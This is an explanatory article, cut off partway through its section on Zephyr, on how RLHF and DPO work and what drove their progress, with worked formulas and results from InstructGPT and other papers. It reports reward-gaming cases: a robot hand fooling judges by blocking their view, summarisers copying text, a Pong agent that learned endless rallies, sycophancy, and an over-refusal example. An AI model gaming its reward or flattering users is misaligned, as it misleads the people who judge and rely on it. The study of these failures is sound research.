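# Preference-based post-training: how far money, cheap checking and commercial demand explain its progress

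## What is preference-based post-training, and what might explain its rapid progress?

Preference-based post-training takes a language model that has learned to predict text and adjusts it using judgements about which of two answers is better. Its best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind developed the approach in the late 2010s to contribute to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. The developers of most leading chat assistants have used some form of it since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

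### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running the model again produces a passage of any length. In the first stage of training, known as pretraining, developers run the model over text from the web, books and code and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. In *Lecture 1* of his course, Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

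Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the course textbook. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

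Better prediction would not close this gap, because likely text is not necessarily good text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave three reasons. Training for likelihood doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so an invented fact counts much like an unexpected synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate everything in its examples, including the poor writing. Finally, when the model generates its own text, it can produce passages unlike anything in its training, where quality falls.

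Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good answers and train it to imitate them. In preference training, they train it on comparisons between answers. A newer kind uses verifiable rewards, which are automatic tests of correctness such as a known solution to a sum or a program that checks code. The combined effect can be large. Lambert describes a small open model, OLMoE, whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers kept most of the pretraining and redid only the post-training. Preference training was one of several methods they used, so it can't be credited with the whole gain.

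### One prompt, two answers

Preference training uses preference pairs, which consist of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones. The other answer is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff", and that "it's basically just physics". The judge picks the first answer, and the prompt, both answers and the choice go into the data.

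Preference-based post-training collects people's choices between answers, rather than asking them to write example answers, because judging is easier than writing. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls this one of the core intuitions behind the method, and it holds for poems, explanations and advice, where nobody could write down a formula for quality. People are also more consistent when they compare answers than when they score each one out of ten.

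A preference pair, however, carries less information than it may seem to. It doesn't include the reason for the choice or show that the preferred answer is right, because the judge still chooses when both answers are correct or both are wrong. Lambert gives the example of a judge who is shown "Paris" and a longer answer that adds the city's age as a capital and the Eiffel Tower, and who prefers the longer one. This choice adds a preference for extra detail to the data. Over many thousands of pairs, such preferences become part of what the model learns.

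In RLHF, developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer by predicting how much judges would like it. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

### From backflips to chat assistants

Alignment research asks how to build AI systems that do what people want from them. Paul Christiano, who led early work on learning from comparisons, described alignment to the interviewer Daniel Filan as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". A highly capable system can still fail at this, and one reason is that it is hard to write down what one wants. Alignment researchers took up comparisons because they offered a way around that difficulty.

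*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for preference-based training using simulated robots and Atari video games rather than language. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the robot or game player learned to maximise the reward it predicted. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought results close to those of ordinary training on the task's true score. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the method matched ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, although no one had written a formula for scoring a backflip.

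This work cost little. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that each Atari game required about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. The results were also easy to check, because the games and most of the robot tasks had a true score that the researchers could withhold from the system and consult afterwards. That score revealed a failure on Pong. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. This is an early case of over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect measure raises the measure while true quality falls.

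Text has no such score, so Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on human comparisons bought from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the result to the original model's text 86 per cent of the time. For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons, and the models became what they called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. The labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, perhaps because some of them checked for copying as a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent among themselves. They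 warned that it was "perilous" to judge a model with the same group of people whose choices had trained it, since a high mark could mean only that the model had fitted their habits.

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, fixed much of this a year later. They trained their labellers closely, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement, which reached 77 per cent on two-way choices. A model of 1.3 billion parameters, trained with 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, beat the human-written summaries 61 per cent of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, did so 43 per cent of the time. This share of comparisons won, called the win rate, became the field's usual measure. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but most of it remained after the researchers corrected for length.

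The cost had changed as well. Reinforcement learning for the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one specialised chip running for a day), and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling. Because of this expense, the team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries. So the experiment shows that training on feedback, with a large labelling effort, beat imitating summaries scraped from Reddit. It does not show how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much from paying for careful human work of any kind.

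Work moved to general assistants in 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, proposed training a model for open-ended conversation and defined an aligned one as "helpful, honest, and harmless". The paper found that learning from preferences clearly beat imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization, but barely beat it where an answer either passes or fails, such as code checked by tests. OpenAI followed in 2022 with InstructGPT, a model for following instructions, and then ChatGPT, which it trained with nearly the same method.

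### Money, checkability or demand

Preference-based training went from a simulated backflip to a product for the general public in five years. Other lines of alignment research did not advance as far. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one (39 per cent) dealt with better use of human feedback, 19 with interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and none with containing an AI that might work against its developers. A count of papers measures effort more than success. Within the feedback category, the methods that companies could sell advanced, while Delaney and colleagues thought research on having AI systems debate each other before a human judge was too immature to help with products already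 in use.

Staffing figures suggest the same. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, puts the number of people who adjust models by optimising their output at over 500 full-time staff "in some sense", with funding from most of the industry. That figure is rough and covers more than preference training. The period of rapid progress may also be over. According to Lambert's lecture, human-preference methods are now evolving far more slowly than newer kinds of post-training.

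Preference-based post-training had the most money, the quickest checks and the most paying customers at the same time. Any one of these could explain its rapid progress, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The first possible explanation is money, since comparisons are expensive, as are the computing and staff needed to use them. If spending was decisive, poor laboratories should lag behind rich ones, and any two goals with equal budgets in a rich laboratory should advance about equally. Some of the history fits this prediction. According to Lambert, doubts about RLHF lasted longest among open research groups that could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, while the companies that embraced it early "ended up winning out". But open groups caught up for a time in late 2023, after DPO gave them a simpler method, before falling behind again.

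Checkability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can judge whether a result is good. Research proceeds by trial and error, so a team that learns within a day whether an idea worked can try far more ideas than one that waits a year. If checkability explains progress, poor laboratories should keep up where results are easy to check, and rich ones should stall where results are hard to check, however much they spend. People can easily judge a summary of a short Reddit post but not a long legal analysis, and Stiennon and colleagues already named tasks that people cannot easily evaluate as the hard case for their method.

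If commercial demand was decisive, the things customers notice, such as clear formatting, a pleasant tone and prompt help with everyday requests, should improve quickly, and faults customers never see should linger. Delaney and colleagues count usefulness among the incentives that steer company safety research. Their example is RLHF, which began as a safety technique and also made models more likely to respond helpfully. If demand was decisive, models' mistakes should also tend to be ones customers enjoy. The obvious candidate is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth.

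A model's mistakes can help show whether commercial demand shaped it, but weak checks can also produce errors that please the judge. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers had no market, yet they drifted towards copying text, which hurried labellers rewarded. Better evidence of demand would be an error that developers could detect and had the money to fix, but that persisted because users liked it.

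### Why the three are hard to separate

When a company sells a chat assistant, its revenue pays for labellers and computing, so demand raises spending. Demand also makes checking cheap, because users judge answers for free when they click a thumb up or down or choose between two answers. The company can also run A/B tests, giving two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing how they respond. Quick checks let investors and managers see that the work is producing results, which brings in more money, and a better product brings in more customers.

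Shared tools connect money, cheap checking and commercial demand. Askell and colleagues used one interface, where people chose between two answers, both to collect training data and to compare finished models. This is efficient, but it means that the same kind of choice both produces progress and measures it. Checking has even become a business. Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell A/B testing to companies.

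Some of the apparent progress in preference training comes from better base models, and pretraining those had its own very large budgets. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

The years before 2022 offer a little evidence, since the method had no paying customers then. Commercial demand cannot explain the backflip or the Reddit summaries, although it may well explain why so many companies later built on them. For the period since, the informative cases are those where one factor changed while the others stayed roughly the same. DPO made training cheaper without changing how people judged the results. Goals within one laboratory can share the same funding but differ greatly in how easily a person can assess them. Faults also differ in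 how customers feel about them. Users dislike a model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, but many like one that praises their ideas. If demand was the stronger force, developers should have fixed the refusals sooner than the praise.

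## How does RLHF turn people's choices into a model's behaviour?

RLHF usually begins with people writing example answers, which developers train the base model to imitate. Judges then compare answers from the resulting model. The reward model and the reinforcement learning follow.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reports the dataset sizes, settings and failures of its RLHF procedure in a detail that commercial developers have seldom matched since. The numbers are small by today's standards, but they show what the method required when it first reached paying customers.

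### Demonstrations and comparisons

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a text predictor whose largest version had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets outside programs send text to the model. For the later stages of training, most prompts came from customers who tried early InstructGPT versions on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. The researchers limited each customer to about 200 prompts. They also kept customers in the test set out of the training set, so that a model could not score well by having seen the same customer's work.

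About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, did the writing and judging. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured how well they spotted sensitive text and how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a rough cut-off at 75 per cent agreement. They supplied the following training data:

| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | What the contractors added |
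|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Together they came to about 620,000 tokens, or roughly five novels. This total overstates how much people wrote, because the researchers multiplied some prompts by recombining the examples inside them. Training on the demonstrations taught GPT-3 to answer a prompt rather than continue it, and the resulting model was the starting point for all the later training steps.

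For the comparisons, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt instead of choosing between two. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, but many of these pairs share an answer. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model saw each answer several times and began to memorise the data after a single pass. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt at once.

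The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, about as often as Stiennon and colleagues' researchers had agreed with each other on summaries. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data rarely shows which choices were close or contested, even though a different judge would probably have reversed more than a quarter of the choices.

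### From choices to scores

The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it produces one number for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. It learns through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If judges prefer A 80 per cent of the time, the odds are four to one, and the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Gaps add up, so if A beats B and B beats C, each 80 per cent of the time, A's score is 2.77 above C's. That corresponds to odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, even if nobody ever compared A with C.

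Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability it gives to the choices people actually made. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is 0.22 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.39 above the rejected one, and 1.61 if it scores the rejected answer higher by the same amount. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

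The formula assumes that every answer has a place on a single scale. A theorem by the economists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern lists the conditions under which a person's preferences fit such a scale, and Lambert argues that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift while they work, depend on how a question is framed, and combine several qualities that one number has to merge. Some are also circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The formula also doesn't distinguish between an 80 per cent preference in which every judge leans the same way with some hesitation and one in which four-fifths of judges firmly prefer one answer and a fifth firmly prefer the other.

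*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes another problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve. A reward model learns what people approve of, given what they can see. The paper cites an experiment in which people judged two-dimensional images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the judges could not tell this from grasping.

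InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, whatever the size of the language model it was training. A 175-billion-parameter version was less stable to train and would have cost much more to run. To test whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular contractors, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the groups they had trained on. Contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate, so the model predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have. Once trained, it could score hundreds of thousands of answers without anyone being paid to read them.

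### What the training maximises

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a language model were trained only to maximise its score, its best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt every time. A model asked for a poem would always write the same one. This would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers had already seen milder versions of the problem in translation, dialogue and code, where models trained on reward alone became repetitive and less fluent.

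RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is:

expected reward − τ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Expected reward is the average score of the new model's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. It is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows quickly if the new model often gives answers that the old one would rarely have given.

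KL divergence, unlike a distance, depends on the direction of measurement. Suppose a model used to give an answer 10 per cent of the time and now always gives it. The divergence of the new model from the old is ln 10, about 2.3. The divergence of the old from the new is infinite, because the new model never gives the other answers that the old one gave. RLHF uses the first direction, which allows the model to drop old answers but penalises it for adopting ones that were very unlikely under the old model.

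The penalty weight τ sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. For any value of τ, the objective has an exact best solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / τ) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model can give only three answers to the question from the previous section, why the sky is blue. A vague answer about light has a probability of 60 per cent and a reward of 0. A short, correct answer has a probability of 30 per cent and a reward of 1. A correct answer that explains the scattering of blue light has a probability of 10 per cent and a reward of 2.

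With τ at 1, the multipliers for the three probabilities are e^0, e^1 and e^2, or 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities. With τ at 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981.

| | Reward | Starting model | After training, τ = 1 | After training, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
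| Short correct answer | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5.2% |
| Correct answer with explanation | 2 | 10% | 34% | 94.6% |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL divergence from start | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

At τ = 1, training keeps a good deal of variety. Always giving the best answer would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. That is lower than the total for the unchanged model (0.50) or the ideal mixture of answers (0.77). At τ = 0.25, the penalty for always giving the best answer falls to 0.58, and the trained model gives that answer almost every time.

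In this ideal form, RLHF only redistributes probability among answers the model could already give, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward. Errors in the reward have an exponential effect on the odds. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, that answer's odds against other answers rise by a factor of 2.7 at τ = 1 and 55 at τ = 0.25, so hard optimisation can turn a judge's small quirk into a frequent behaviour in the model.

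Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. They treat the starting model as the prior belief and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. On this reading, training can fail because the reward describes the wrong target or because training does not reach the target. More computing helps with the second problem, but only better judgements help with the first. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on practical settings such as τ.

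### How PPO gets near the ideal

The formula describes the ideal model but gives no direct way to build it, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and even a short answer has far too many possible wordings to list. OpenAI instead used PPO, an algorithm that moves the model towards the ideal in small steps. John Schulman and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

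In each round of InstructGPT's training, the model wrote answers to 512 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and the program subtracted τ times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer had become since the start. Another network, the value function, estimated the expected score at that point. PPO then raised the probability of tokens in answers that scored above the estimate and lowered it for tokens in answers that scored below.

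PPO's distinctive feature is a limit on each step. It computes the ratio of each token's probability to its probability at the start of the round. In InstructGPT, once that ratio had moved more than 20 per cent in the direction the score favoured, moving it further brought no additional gain. Without some such limit, a few lucky scores could cause a very large change, and the scores are a poor guide to a model that no longer resembles the one that wrote the answers. The KL penalty, by contrast, restrains the total distance from the starting model. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), PPO-style methods optimise stand-ins that only approximate the penalised objective.

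InstructGPT's training stopped after 256,000 answers, or about 500 rounds, with τ at 0.02. Taken literally, the exponential formula at that value would multiply the relative odds of two answers by e^69 for a reward gap of 1.39, leaving almost nothing but the top-scoring answers. A run of 500 cautious rounds presumably ends far short of that, so the length of training matters as well as τ. Ouyang and colleagues' tests fit this. People rated the models poorly when τ was 0 or 2, and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. When the researchers doubled the length of training for their smallest model, its scores on two reading-comprehension tests fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

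### What customers would have noticed

In the main test, the contractors chose between answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points. Some of that lead came from GPT-3's need for careful prompting. InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given the best introductory text from a competition between two of the researchers.

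In the best-known result, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues scored both models by comparing them with the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations.

Ouyang and colleagues checked two possible sources of bias in these figures. The test prompts came from people already using InstructGPT, so they may have suited it, and the judges included contractors whose choices had trained it, a practice Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. Results were much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and new contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But the new contractors came from the same two suppliers, so the second check shows only that the preferences extended beyond the original 40 people. The original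 contractors were mostly young and English-speaking, and 44 per cent of those who answered a survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

InstructGPT also improved on GPT-3 in some ways besides how often people preferred its answers. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic passages. Its scores on two tests of social bias did not improve.

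Another comparison bears on whether easy checking or commercial demand steered the work. FLAN and T0 were public collections of language tasks, mostly ones that a program can mark, such as classification. Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from one of the collections. InstructGPT, with its few tens of thousands of prompts, beat these models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues explained the gap partly by what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Human comparisons made it possible to measure performance on those open-ended requests too, but they took contractors' time.

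### Where InstructGPT got worse

Training on customers' prompts made GPT-3 worse at some other tasks. On prompts without worked examples, plain PPO training lowered the largest GPT-3's score from 64.3 to 43.7 on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test; from 38.9 to 24.2 on French-to-English translation; and from 27.5 to 13.1 on DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers in a passage. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a loss of ability that makes developers less likely to adopt a safety method.

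To restore the lost scores, OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, with eight passages from GPT-3's original training data for every training answer. In the version it released as InstructGPT, the SQuADv2 score recovered to 59.9 and the translation score to 34.3, but DROP reached only 15.2. Strengthening the KL penalty would have been simpler, but even a hundredfold increase in its coefficient τ did not bring the scores all the way back, and it sharply reduced the reward.

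Other faults came from the judgements themselves. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories instead of rejecting the premise. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could predict the result. The researchers suspected that the model hedged because they had told their 40 contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned this preference from the contractors' rankings.

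The contractors also followed different priorities at different stages. They put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In line with its training, InstructGPT followed instructions even when told to be offensive, and in that case its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

### A small outlay beside pretraining

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The two post-training runs together used about 1.8 per cent as much computing as the pretraining. The researchers did not give a total for wages, but they described the cost of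 data and computing, including experiments, as a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

In return, OpenAI got a change that customers could see in the first answer they read. Its researchers concluded that, for customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API, which *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product.

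The comparison with pretraining makes RLHF look cheaper than it is. According to the same announcement, the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out by prompting. The 1.8 per cent achieved so much because the model had already gained the knowledge in pretraining. A laboratory without a strong base model could not have achieved the same improvement for the same sum, so the method is cheap mainly for companies that are already rich.

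All three possible explanations for the method's progress were present in this project. The project had a modest budget but built on a very expensive model. Ouyang and colleagues valued the work partly because it gave them a clear feedback loop on what worked, in a field whose research had been rather abstract. Customers supplied most of the prompts, so their requests shaped the training. Ouyang and colleagues saw a danger in this, since a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

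### Labels from machines

Better chips made the rest of this recipe cheaper but not the human comparisons, so developers looked for substitutes. Anthropic's researchers tried one in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They wrote a short list of principles, had a model criticise and revise its own answers using them, and then trained it on the revisions. Next they had a language model read two answers and choose the one that better fitted a principle from the list. They trained a reward model on those choices in the usual way. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, while the model supplied those for harmlessness.

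The training steps after labelling stay the same. The Bradley-Terry formula works on a machine's choices just as it does on a person's, so any bias in the LLM judge passes into the reward, as a contractor's bias would. People still have to choose the principles, but they do so once instead of thousands of times. Lambert reports that many groups new to RLHF now skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest commercial models is not public.

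### Rewards from several sources

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that training on human preferences and training on verifiable rewards use the same formula for the objective and differ only in where the reward comes from. Developers can therefore add reward signals together, and recent disclosures show that they do.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. After imitation training, OpenAI runs reinforcement learning on signals from a variety of sources. These reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI wrote that the signals it chooses and how it weights them shape the model's behaviour, but it did not publish the weights.

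According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the reinforcement learning for its R1 model on reasoning problems with checkable answers. A last stage mixed those problems with reward models trained on general preferences, to polish the result. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute ran the preference stage earlier, with about a million pairs, and finished with verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts. In 2026, several developers trained separate specialist models and then merged their skills into one. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each drew on more than ten specialists.

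Rubrics are now a common middle ground between a test of correctness and a bare preference. A rubric breaks quality down into written criteria, an LLM judge checks each one, and the results are combined into a single reward. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Each partly avoids a weakness of the other. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that a reward model needs preference data and can be opaque, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Developers may also reward style, consistency or length directly.

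When training uses many reward signals, a fault in a minor one can still spread. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. The company traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which one reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* that it had removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins at once.

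## What did DPO change, and how cheap did it make the research?

Running PPO as OpenAI did for InstructGPT takes four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value function. The model also has to write fresh answers in every round, which is slow, and training is often unstable. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University pursued the same objective without most of this machinery. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, they trained the language model directly on the preference pairs, with a single loss formula.

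### Solving for the reward

The derivation starts from the exponential solution in the previous section, which gives the best model for any reward. RLHF begins with a reward and looks for that model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward instead:

reward = τ × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) + τ × ln Z

Any model, compared with its starting point, therefore implies a reward. Answers that have become likelier have a high reward, and answers that have become rarer have a low one. The obstacle is Z, the sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the subtraction the two Z terms cancel:

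P(A beats B) = sigmoid(τ × [change in A's log-probability − change in B's log-probability])

The changes are measured from the starting model to the new one, and can be computed for any text by running both models. DPO then uses the same loss as the reward model, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual choice, but lowers it by adjusting the language model itself.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and training has moved two answers as follows:

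| | Log-probability at the start | Log-probability now | Change | Implied reward (without the Z term) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −12 | −10 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −11 | −13 | −2 | −0.2 |

At the start of training, both changes are zero, so the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of one half and the loss is 0.693. When the gap in implied reward reaches 0.4, the probability rises to 0.599 (the sigmoid of 0.4) and the loss falls to 0.513.

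Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the change depends on how much probability the formula still gives to the wrong order, which was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.40. As the model learns to rank a pair correctly, that pair has less effect on training. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model's writing could break down.

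The penalty weight τ works as it does in RLHF. If judges prefer one answer by four to one, the loss is lowest when the implied rewards differ by 1.39. To reach that difference, the odds between the two answers have to shift by a factor of four if τ is 1, and by a factor of about a million if τ is 0.1.

### The first tests against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, a version of GPT-2 continued film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so its score could serve as the true reward. The researchers made 22 training runs across the methods and compared the reward each reached with its divergence from the starting model. DPO achieved higher reward at every level of divergence, even against a version of PPO that could use the true score directly.

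The second task reused the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected at OpenAI. The researchers trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge its summaries against ones people had written. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent, each at its best temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words). DPO's win rate also fell less as the temperature rose. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of the time and PPO 26 per cent.

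People then compared the two and preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. With 272 responses, the true figure could by chance be anywhere from about 52 to 64 per cent. On the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO 54 per cent of the time when its instructions asked for concise summaries and 47 per cent when they didn't, so the wording changed which method it favoured.

For the third task, single replies in conversation, the researchers used 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had released with human preferences. DPO did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for everyday use. The comparison with PPO was weak on this task. The researchers took a public PPO-trained model and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, a small open base model with no preference training. This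 suggests a problem with that model's training run more than with PPO itself.

### Zephyr

Open-model developers took up DPO within months. In October 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. It made Zephyr from Mistral 7B, an open base model from the French company Mistral AI, without any human labelling (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023).

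For the imitation stage, they started with 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The first model trained on these got capital letters wrong and opened answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so they filtered the set down to about 200,000. The preference pairs came from a public collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models, rated by GPT-4. They used the top-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

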